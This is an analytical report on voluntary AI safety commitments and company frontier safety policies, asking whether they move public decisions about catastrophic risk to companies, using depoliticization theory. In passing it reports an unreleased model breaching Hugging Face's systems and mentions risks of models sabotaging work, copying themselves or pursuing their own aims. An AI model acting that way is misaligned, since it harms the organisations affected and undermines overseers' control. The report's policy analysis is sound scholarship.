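# Voluntary AI Safety Commitments and the Shift of Public Decisions to Companies

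## The voluntary commitments and who made them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies about how they will test, secure and release their AI models. No law requires companies to make these promises, and a promise is not legally binding by itself. Most of the important ones come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Since 2023, the main rules on catastrophic risks from these models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, have often been voluntary commitments.

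The White House announced one list of commitments in July 2023, and the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Developers have also written their own policies on severe risks, called frontier safety policies. Some critics think these documents are a case of depoliticization, political scientists' term for a narrowing of democratic politics that constrains choice over a matter of public concern. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what the companies promised and who wrote the documents.

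### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The day's fact sheet, which survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI governance documents, groups eight promises under safety, security and trust. The companies undertook to:

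1. attack their own models on purpose to find flaws (the practice is called red-teaming), using both staff and outside experts;
2. share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from outside attackers and from insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by paying bounties;
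5. develop watermarks or similar tools so that users can tell when sound or images come from an AI system;
6. publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and what people should not use it for;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced systems that help with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

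The commitments vary a lot in firmness. The eighth comes close to describing what the companies wanted to do anyway. The first is the most specific. The full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, lists dangers for testers to look at, including biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and models that copy themselves. But *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the companies had not said how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, publish the finding and still release the model without breaking the letter of its promise.

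The promises were also narrow. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which the text illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2, so they covered no model already on the market. The companies intended the promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

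The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on September 12, 2023. This brought the number of companies to 15. The eight promises stayed the same, but officials changed some of the wording around them. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the model-specific clauses apply to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Under the July wording, a firm like Adobe or Cohere could have released one model after another behind the industry frontier without those clauses ever applying. Other edits gave the companies more room. For example, testers now had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

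Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from May 21, 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed them, the same number as signed the White House list. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists nine White House signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection AI, IBM and Cohere) and seven newcomers (xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Unlike the White House list, it includes companies from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and France. In February 2025 the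 UK government added more names to the official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brings the total to 20.

The preamble to the Seoul text repeats the eight White House promises, in the same order and nearly the same words, as "current best practices". The new part was each company's promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Under eight numbered paragraphs (available in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)), the companies were to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They were also to say which safeguards they would use, assign responsibility inside the company, and be open with the public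 and governments about how they carried all this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

Paragraph II matters most for the question of who decides. Each company sets its own thresholds, the points at which a severe risk from one of its models would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequate safeguards were in place. The company must explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them, and someone should be able to check whether a model has crossed them. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government (that of the country where it has its headquarters). But it takes that input "as appropriate", and the text gives no government the power to approve or reject the thresholds. Two companies that sign the same document could therefore set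 quite different thresholds.

Under Paragraph IV, a company continues to develop and deploy a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. This ties release to test results, which GovAI had found the White House text failed to do. It is also remarkable that sixteen competing companies signed it. Still, each company sets its own threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

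### How a frontier safety policy works

The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks, which this report calls frontier safety policies. Their basic unit is the if-then commitment, which requires stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The oldest is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) first released on September 19, 2023. Its October 2024 version shows how if-then commitments work.

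For example, a model might give real help to someone who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic sets a written threshold in advance for how much help would be too much. Its staff then test new models at regular intervals, which the October 2024 version of the policy set at six months. They must try hard to draw out the model's best performance, because a weak test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. If the model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must move to a stricter set of safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Otherwise, the existing safeguards stay as they are.

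The deployment half of ASL-3 is meant to stop misuse by customers. Anthropic planned four layers for it: checks on who gets what kind of access, automatic filters that screen questions and answers, slower monitoring that looks for misuse afterwards, and a quick response when somebody finds a way past the filters. The security half is meant to stop theft of the weights, and one planned measure was to require more than one person to authorize access to them. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding at the time, so it had committed more firmly to meeting a higher standard than to the standard's exact contents.

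It can also be hard to tell whether a model has met the condition that triggers a commitment. Another threshold in the policy concerned AI systems able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Publishing the report was cautious, but Anthropic was still the one deciding whether its own product had crossed the threshold.

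OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The three best-known policies were therefore older than the Seoul commitment to have one. In the UK government press release, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, described the Seoul text as a step towards wider use of practices like the Preparedness Framework. Many companies met the request at the last moment. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by Peter Wildeford, lists new policies from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 around the time of the French summit, along with an update from Google DeepMind. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which has policies from twelve developers, though several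 Seoul signatories are missing.

### Authorship, amendment and breach

Government officials did the most to shape the White House text. The newsletter article *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* reported that they formulated the terms in consultation with technology leaders, and OpenAI said the White House coordinated the process. The administration described itself as developing the commitments and consulted twenty other governments about them. Each company could reject the terms by declining to sign. A legal commentary of July 25, 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, observed that the companies agreed only to what they wanted to agree to, and that the data used to train models did not seem to be on the list. The text has no procedure for amendment, but the White House reworded it for the second group of signatories.

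The same commentary made the best case that a breach could have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers. It had already brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy and advertising codes. It also judges a statement by the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, which limits the protection a company gets from vague drafting. State authorities have nearly identical powers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine was more cautious. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), it noted that the announcement contained no enforcement or compliance mechanism, and said only that a company in breach could be exposed to the FTC's authority. The cautious reading seems right to me, because the FTC can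 act against a false statement, but a promise to "prioritize" research is very hard to prove false.

Accounts of who wrote the Seoul text differ. According to the British press release, the two governments secured the companies' agreement, but the Korean minister quoted in it said the companies had established the commitments in collaboration with the governments. AGORA classifies the document as a private-sector proposal. The signatories kept the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they explain the changes publicly. The text contains no penalty for a breach, though a company that ignores it faces embarrassment and perhaps questions from its home government. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that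 the agreements "speak for themselves".

The position is simpler for a frontier safety policy, because the developer writes it and can rewrite it. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. The company has some internal checks. Staff can report suspected violations, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance structure, can ask for outside review of the company's risk reports. But without a statute, the company decides what consequences a breach has. When Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, it disclosed the lapse and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. The FTC argument presumably extends to these policies, at least for American companies, because the policies are also public statements.

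People disagree about how the voluntary commitments affected public authority. Some think they moved public decisions into private hands, because a population should decide how much risk of catastrophe it bears, and the Seoul text has each company decide separately. Others see the commitments as a stopgap. The White House called its list a "bridge to government action", the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said at Seoul that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the commitments, and in commentary from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the researcher Michael Depp wrote that getting beyond nonbinding statements would take an act of Congress and international agreement. A third group thinks private bodies should set such rules because they know the technology and can revise a rule faster than a legislature can. The disagreement is partly about democratic principle,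 but a good part of it is factual. It depends on whether companies keep their word, whether their promises weakened the demand for law or led to it, and who decides now that some statutes exist.

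## What political scientists mean by depoliticization

The term depoliticization comes largely from the study of British government and has several meanings. The broadest, a narrowing of democratic politics, comes from Matthew Flinders and Matt Wood's opening article in the April 2014 special issue of *Policy & Politics* on the subject. This narrowing can happen when a minister hands a decision to an expert body, when newspapers stop covering a topic, or when politicians persuade voters that nothing can be done about it. Anyone who says that AI companies' commitments depoliticized something therefore needs to specify which of these they mean.

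### Governing at one remove

Wamsley (2025), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, traces the idea of depoliticization to the crises of the 1970s, when some economists argued that elected politicians could not manage an economy well. In their view, politicians would stimulate the economy before an election and leave the inflation for afterwards. They could promise to keep inflation low, but firms and workers would know that politicians had a reason to break this promise. The proposed remedy was to take these decisions away from people who had to win elections. During the 1990s, most capitalist states made their central banks independent, and some also adopted fiscal rules that limit government borrowing.

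Peter Burnham gave the standard account of depoliticization in a 2001 article on Britain's New Labour government. He defined it as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". A government can do this by delegating a decision to an independent authority or by tying itself to a rule. It can also submit to an outside standard, such as the gold standard or the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which limited how far European currencies could move against each other.

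For example, suppose interest rates have to rise, which hurts people with mortgages. If the finance minister raises rates, they will blame the minister. If an independent central bank raises them, the minister can reply that the decision belongs to the bank. The government still gets the lower inflation it wanted and avoids much of the anger.

In *Depoliticisation*, Burnham (2015) treats depoliticization as itself a political act, in which the government may give up less control than it seems to. Burnham writes that state managers who distance themselves from contested decisions may "paradoxically enhance political control". British governments, for example, impose fiscal rules on themselves, and Wamsley notes that politicians often break or adjust them. The fact that a decision has been formally transferred is therefore weak evidence about who controls the outcome.

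Flinders and Buller (2006) thought that this literature lacked clear definitions, so in *Depoliticisation* they distinguished three tactics. In their account, politicians try to govern indirectly, or to persuade the public that it can no longer reasonably hold them responsible for an issue. The institutional tactic is to create a body at arm's length from ministers. The rule-based tactic is to adopt a rule that leaves ministers little discretion. The preference-shaping tactic is to convince people that the government's policy is the only realistic one. Flinders and Buller called the result "arena-shifting" because the politics moves elsewhere rather than disappearing.

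### Hay's map of spheres

In Burnham's account, governments do the depoliticizing. Colin Hay's book *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) offered something more general, a map of the places where an issue can be. Hay took politics to be "the realm of contingency and deliberation", meaning that an issue is political if people could settle it differently and can argue about how. His map has four spheres:

1. the governmental sphere, where ministers and legislatures deal with an issue directly;
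2. the public but non-governmental sphere, which includes public debate and bodies outside ministers' direct control;
3. the private sphere of individual and family choice;
4. the realm of necessity, where fate or nature rules and nobody has a choice.

An issue is most political in the first sphere and not political at all in the fourth. openDemocracy's book review *Why We Hate Politics by Colin Hay* explains that politicization moves an issue step by step from necessity towards government, and that depoliticization is the same process in reverse. The table gives an example of each move. Several of these examples are Hay's own, according to Toplišek's *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*.

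| Boundary | Politicization | Depoliticization |
|---|---|---|
| Governmental and public | Parliament takes up the question of whether parents may smack their children | A government hands interest rates to an independent central bank |
| Public and private | Social movements turn what people had seen as personal troubles into public questions | Politicians leave environmental damage to the choices of individual shoppers |
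| Private and necessity | People question religious taboos that earlier generations took as fixed | Politicians present an economic policy as something that globalization forces on the country |

Hay thought that moves away from government had outnumbered moves towards it over the previous thirty years, and that this helped explain why people had come to despise politicians.

Depoliticization is a movement on this map, so an issue has to be in a sphere before it can leave it. The map also has no obvious place for companies. Hay discussed the privatization of British state assets in the 1980s, but his private sphere is mostly about individuals and households. A large company is legally private, but newspapers and campaigners can argue about its decisions, which puts those decisions in Hay's public sphere.

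### The three forms of Wood and Flinders

By 2014 Wood and Flinders had come to think that scholars were paying too much attention to ministers. In *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, a blog post about their article, Wood points out that the media, interest groups and ordinary people also affect whether an issue loses its political character. The article named each move away from government on Hay's map.

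In governmental depoliticization, the kind Burnham described, ministers delegate a decision to experts or arm's-length bodies. Reardon and Marsden (2020), in *Exploring the role of the state in the depoliticisation of UK transport*, list three tools that Wood and Flinders found in the literature. Two, new agencies and binding rules, were already familiar. The third is to spread responsibility over so many organizations that nobody can tell whom to blame.

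Societal depoliticization moves an issue from the public sphere to the private sphere. According to Wood, politicians, journalists, interest groups and celebrities discuss the issue less, so it no longer gets a full public hearing.

Discursive depoliticization moves an issue into the realm of necessity, even if people are debating it loudly. In Wood's example, people may discuss immigration constantly but consider only one policy, which is to limit it as far as possible. Public debate about climate change would also be depoliticized if everyone assumed that humans could do nothing about it.

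The three forms can reinforce each other. Ministers find it easier to delegate an issue when few people care about it, and debate often declines when they do. Reardon and Marsden followed British transport policy over about thirty years, using more than 150 documents, and coded their findings by form. In 1989 the government forecast that traffic would more than double by 2025 and promised £6 billion for new roads. Protesters fought the schemes, and researchers showed that new roads bring extra traffic. Campaigners then wanted a national target for reducing traffic, but ministers passed the problem to local councils, citing the advice of an arm's-length commission that the government itself had established. They also described the choice of how to travel as a matter for individuals and said that a growing economy needed growing traffic. The last claim was doubtful, since car travel per person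 fell by about 10% after the mid-1990s, according to the transport department's own statistics.

The public still contested transport policy. By February 2007 a petition against national road pricing had 1.8 million signatures, and when Greater Manchester held a referendum on a local charge, 79.2% of voters rejected it. But people mobilized mainly against proposed solutions, such as new roads and charges, and fewer challenged the underlying assumption that traffic had to grow. Reardon and Marsden conclude that researchers need to say which part of an issue became less political. This seems right, because some parts of transport policy became more political over the period while others became less so.

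### Criticisms of the typology

Hay himself criticized the typology in 2014. Kanninen (2018), in *Post-politics of (Scottish) planning*, reports that Hay turned instead to the political theorist Steven Lukes, who distinguished three dimensions of power: winning a decision openly, controlling the agenda so that some conflicts never come up for decision, and shaping what others want, in which case there may be no visible conflict. Lukes's scheme sorts cases by the kind of power somebody uses, while Wood and Flinders sort them by where the issue ends up. Lukes's scheme has some advantages for analyzing a dispute about who decides. It also shows why studies that measure public debate cannot treat silence as proof of agreement.

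Fawcett and Marsh (2014), in *Depoliticisation, Governance and Political Participation*, wanted more attention to metagovernance, or setting the terms on which other bodies govern. A government that delegates a decision may still choose who receives it, what limits apply and when to take it back. Fawcett and Marsh also argued that depoliticization and repoliticization go on at the same time. Reardon and Marsden's transport study supports the point about metagovernance. They found that central government was the main driver even of the societal and discursive forms of depoliticization, which Wood and Flinders had introduced to look beyond the state. But this is a single case, and it concerns roads, which governments mostly build and pay for. The state may be less dominant where companies own the technology.

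Other critics think the whole approach is too small in scale. Toplišek objects that Hay's map leaves out ideology, since it can show that an issue moved but not why so many issues moved the same way in the same decades. Wamsley makes a similar complaint about the literature as a whole, and divides it into two camps. The first is Burnham's, which draws on Open Marxism, a school which holds that any capitalist state must keep economic relations out of politics. But if every capitalist state depoliticizes all the time, the concept cannot pick out particular acts. The second camp, Hay and those who followed him, can pick out particular acts because they study politicians' tactics and ideas, but Wamsley objects that they often cannot explain why some ideas win.

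Wamsley's alternative draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who thought that a ruling class governs not only by force but also by persuading others that its interests are everyone's. In this account, governments began removing important decisions from popular control in the 1980s and offered stability and growth in return. The 2008 financial crisis broke that bargain. Voters left their traditional parties, and populist movements on the left and right grew by promising to take back control. Yet the unelected bodies kept their power, and some gained more. Wamsley cites the Bank of England, which helped shape the market reaction that defeated Liz Truss's budget plans.

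This is a plausible history of the period, and it explains the backlash better than a list of tactics could. It is much less useful for judging a single arrangement, because it is hard to think of an observation about one policy that would count against it. In *When Democracy Fails*, Flinders and Wood offer a narrower version of the backlash argument that is easier to check. They argue that politicians distance themselves from the public to preserve their ability to govern, the public tries to close the gap, and politicians respond by creating more distance. If this is correct, public debate may fall after a decision moves away from government and then rise again, so a study's result could depend on when it ends.

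### Relocation and salience

A more basic difficulty is what societal depoliticization means. Wood writes that it is the privatization of issues "not formally, but in terms of their salience as topics in public debate". Under this definition, it depends on how prominent an issue is, not on who makes the decision. The original article seems to use a wider definition. In the passages that Reardon and Marsden quote, Wood and Flinders also mention choice, capacity and a "shift towards individualised responses to collective social challenges". That could reasonably be read to include a change in who is responsible for dealing with a problem.

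The difference matters because the claim about AI commitments is mainly about who decides, so how much people talk about AI neither supports nor refutes it. The label "governmental" depoliticization does not fit the claim well, because its usual examples are bodies that a government creates and can abolish, and no government created OpenAI or Google. It is better to replace the labels with two separate tests, one for whether decisions have moved to companies and one for salience.

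Applying the relocation test means taking a specific decision, such as the level of interest rates, and finding out who made it before the change, who makes it afterwards and who can overrule them. An arrangement passes if a public body used to make the decision and private actors now make it without needing that body's approval. If a government sells a state-owned telephone company and the new owners decide where to lay cables, that decision has moved. An arrangement fails if a public body still makes the decision or keeps effective control of it. Burnham's point about indirect control matters here, since a minister who can easily take a decision back has lost little. Central bank independence passes only a weaker version of the test, because the decision left elected politicians but a central bank is normally still a public body.

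An arrangement also does not count as depoliticization if private actors had been making the decision all along, because on Hay's map an issue cannot leave a place where it never was. I think there should be an exception when there is good evidence that the government would otherwise have acted, such as a withdrawn bill, and not just a general feeling that somebody ought to have legislated. If a government drops a bill to regulate an industry after the industry promises to behave, no decision has moved, but the public has lost one that it would otherwise have had.

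To test salience, researchers could compare public attention before and after the change, using news coverage, parliamentary debates, petitions, or polls on which issues people consider important. An arrangement passes if attention falls and nothing else explains the fall, such as a war that dominates the news or a solution to the problem. It fails if attention stays level or rises, as it did when 1.8 million people signed the road-pricing petition. If hardly anyone was discussing the issue beforehand, low salience may have made the change easier, but the change did not cause it.

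Attention is also different from opposition. In a 2017 post for the Sheffield Political Economy Research Institute, Wood says we see depoliticization "in action" when arm's-length institutions are combined with a decline in public opposition to the policies they recommend. People can keep discussing a policy after they have stopped opposing it, as in the immigration example, so a count of newspaper articles could miss this decline. A good study of salience would therefore record which options people were debating as well as how much they debated.

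The two tests can give opposite results for the same issue. Wood's examples are IVF treatment and prostitution, which governments may handle at arm's length while the public argues about them intensely. The 2017 post describes a messier case, the aftermath of the Grenfell Tower fire in London. Some people tried to depoliticize the fire by treating it as the result of human error, or by treating the public grief as an overreaction. At the time of writing, they had failed and public debate remained intense, but Theresa May's government had set terms for the public inquiry that largely excluded systemic questions about the funding of social housing. Similarly, AI companies could be deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable while the public is arguing about AI more than ever.

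## The case that the commitments moved public decisions to companies

The argument that voluntary commitments moved public decisions to companies has three premises:

1. Some choices about AI risk are public in kind, because they settle how much danger other people must live with.
2. The commitments leave these choices to the companies that build the models.
3. The people who would suffer the harm have no forum in which to contest what the companies choose.

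If all three are true, companies are making public decisions that nobody outside them has to approve. The relocation test also requires that the decisions would otherwise have been in public hands, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Each step is easier to check with an example, such as the decision about how much help with a biological weapon a model may give before its developer refuses to release it.

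### Why the choice is public

Developers can measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. They can give the model to one group of biology graduates and only a search engine to another, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless substitute task. Deciding how much help is too much also requires a value judgment. Suppose tests suggested that a model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 but also speed up work on vaccines. Specialists could argue about the numbers, but they have no particular training in deciding whether the public should accept the added risk in return for faster vaccine work. The victims of an epidemic would include people who had never used the model and had no way to opt out of the risk.

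Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a similar argument from the history of nuclear safety. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, who held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. They argue that elected representatives, regulators and experts set American safety thresholds through broad deliberation, but that industry labs and safety organizations with an interest in the outcome have taken over setting them for AI.

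Their main concern is military AI, and they slightly overstate the contrast with nuclear power. Starr, who had worked on commercializing nuclear power, recommended one of the thresholds they cite, an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Technologists were therefore proposing thresholds in that case too. The history still supports a weaker point, that who drafts a threshold matters less than who has the power to reject it.

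Carmakers also make decisions that endanger strangers, and few people would call those decisions public. But carmakers must meet a legal minimum set by a regulator, and a bad choice about brakes kills far fewer people than an epidemic could.

Anthropic accepts much of this premise. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. It adds that actors may have very different views of good risk assessment. Anthropic would also gain from rules that bind its competitors, so this is not purely a concession. Still, it is hard to argue that these decisions are a private matter when one of the companies making them thinks third parties should make them.

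### Who decides under the Seoul text and a company policy

The White House list contained no thresholds, so it left the biological question entirely to each company. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, read the Seoul clause on thresholds as covering risks "deemed by it" (the company) to be intolerable. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the practice in the same way in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which examines how developers define thresholds that keep severe risks within acceptable levels.

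The table compares AGORA's copy of the Seoul text with Anthropic's July 2026 policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out that policy.

| Question | Seoul commitments | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The company, with input from its home government "as appropriate" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
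| Who judges whether a model has crossed it? | The company, which should consider outside evaluations as appropriate | Staff assess the model, and the chief executive and the officer make the final determination |
| Who grants exceptions? | No procedure | The company, which can exempt trusted users from its filters |
| Who hears objections? | The company explains how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | The officer, an executive or a board member hears reports from staff; the public has no equivalent channel |

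Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists.

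Anthropic revised the higher threshold in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The change may well have been a technical improvement, but a word like "significantly" also involves a judgment about how much extra danger is acceptable, and no public body had to agree to it. Under the Seoul text, thresholds should align with international agreements to which the company's home government is a party. The obvious one here is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but does not specify how much help software may give, so aligning with it leaves nearly the whole choice open.

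The company also decides what happens after a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. Under the more demanding industry recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

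The policy's remaining commitments to delay a model apply only to models that could largely automate AI research, in certain competitive situations. The current policy therefore sets no level of biological help at which Anthropic must refuse to release a model. The chief executive and the officer decide whether to release it, and a published risk report explains whether they think the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the decision rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other AI systems already pose. Anthropic's Seoul promise to refuse release in the extreme case adds no outside limit, because the company also sets the threshold for that case.

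A less obvious part of the same power is deciding who gets exceptions. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to ask questions that the filters block, so it makes sense to exempt some users. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed to vet such users for trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Someone has to do this vetting, but whoever does it decides which laboratories get help with dangerous biology.

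OpenAI divides the work similarly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on the safeguards, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. The company can also revise the framework when a model comes close to a limit. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. It had determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities, and another unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, but OpenAI would still decide what they are.

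### Whether anyone outside can object

A resident of a large city who thinks Anthropic's biological threshold is too lax can write to a newspaper or to the company, but cannot appeal to anyone with the power to change it. Even Anthropic's staff could not use the internal reporting process to challenge the threshold, because that process covers breaches of the policy, and a lax threshold is not a breach.

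External review does not fill the gap. Anthropic must commission a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering this requirement. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a release. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but does not assess the outcomes. A complaint to the FTC would not help either, because keeping a weak promise is not deceptive.

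*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) presents the most systematic published version of this complaint. It rates six governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six standards from political theory. The accountability standard has three conditions, taken from the scholar Mark Bovens: outsiders can see what the decision-maker does, a competent body can require it to justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The non-domination standard, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, requires that nobody hold an uncontrolled power to interfere in other people's lives, so those affected need a practical way to challenge, review and override decisions.

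Rost rates the voluntary commitments worst of the six. They are rated as failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and institutional resilience, and as strained on the other two standards. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's system for medical devices that use AI "strong" on accountability, partly because the agency can recall a device, and "adequate" on non-domination.

Rost acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree with these ratings on borderline cases. Rost's finding that none of the three accountability conditions is working does seem too harsh, since companies publish a good deal about their tests, and Anthropic now shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. But the information is not always usable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders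 could hardly predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word. Rost's finding is better supported on the other two conditions, since neither the Seoul text nor Anthropic's policy gives an outside body the power to demand a justification and then impose a penalty.

By Pettit's standard, a power that nobody can check is a form of domination even when a well-meaning person holds it. A defender could answer that Anthropic has used its power carefully, but that would not meet this standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, grants that the company generally cares about the safety of its models, but observes that it can change the policy at any time, so that "the central principle is trust".

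### From private power to depoliticization

Rost describes how the arrangement works now but does not show that a decision moved to companies. The claim that the White House and Seoul commitments are a case of societal depoliticization is pieced together from several related arguments.

Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* comes closest to the wording of the relocation claim and makes almost the same argument. It says that ethics-based governance of AI may "depoliticise" political questions, including what risk is acceptable, by moving them from democratic arenas to technical and managerial ones. But Unver's cases are technical standards, codes of conduct and regulatory sandboxes under the EU's AI Act, where a legislature acted first and then left part of the work to others, which is closer to ordinary delegation. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and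 Menzat (2025) study public statements by influential technology commentators and find assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic intervention. Their finding resembles discursive depoliticization and concerns how people talk about AI rather than who sets a threshold.

Other critics think the problem is larger than thresholds. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues point out that officials in 2023 spoke of a turning point for humanity and then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes. They ask who sets the agenda for frontier AI and who decides when, where and how people deploy it. They propose treating AI as a global public utility under democratic control. On this view, even if a public authority set the biological threshold, companies would still choose which models to build. That may be correct, but it is an objection to private ownership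 of the technology, and it would apply even if no company had signed a voluntary commitment.

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, suggests that companies gained so much influence because most safety work has been voluntary and industry-led, and governments came to regulate "in lockstep with" industry expertise. Its evidence includes the American and British AI safety institutes, which worked with firms such as Scale AI and Anthropic on testing. This cooperation is weak evidence of regulatory capture by itself, because any regulator has to learn about a new technology from the people who build it. Evidence that such cooperation made a biological test easier to pass would be much more persuasive. Khlaaf and West work at the same institute, so the two sources are not fully independent.

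### Whether there was a public decision to move

The main objection is that no state had ever decided how much biological help an AI model may give, because until recently no model could give enough to worry about. Companies were already choosing what to release without asking permission, and the commitments added some limits to that choice. OpenAI describes its framework in similar terms, as a guide to planning "what our company would do" as dangerous capabilities emerge. The dates also support the objection, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies before the Seoul summit opened.

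People disagree partly because they describe the decision differently. US laboratories must register with the government before they may hold pathogens such as anthrax, so the state has long controlled who may handle the materials for a biological weapon. It has mostly left scientific publishing alone. A model that coaches a novice through a laboratory procedure falls somewhere between a vial of anthrax and a textbook, and whether people say the decision was always public or never was depends on which comparison they make. Neither comparison settles the matter, so it is better to look at what governments did.

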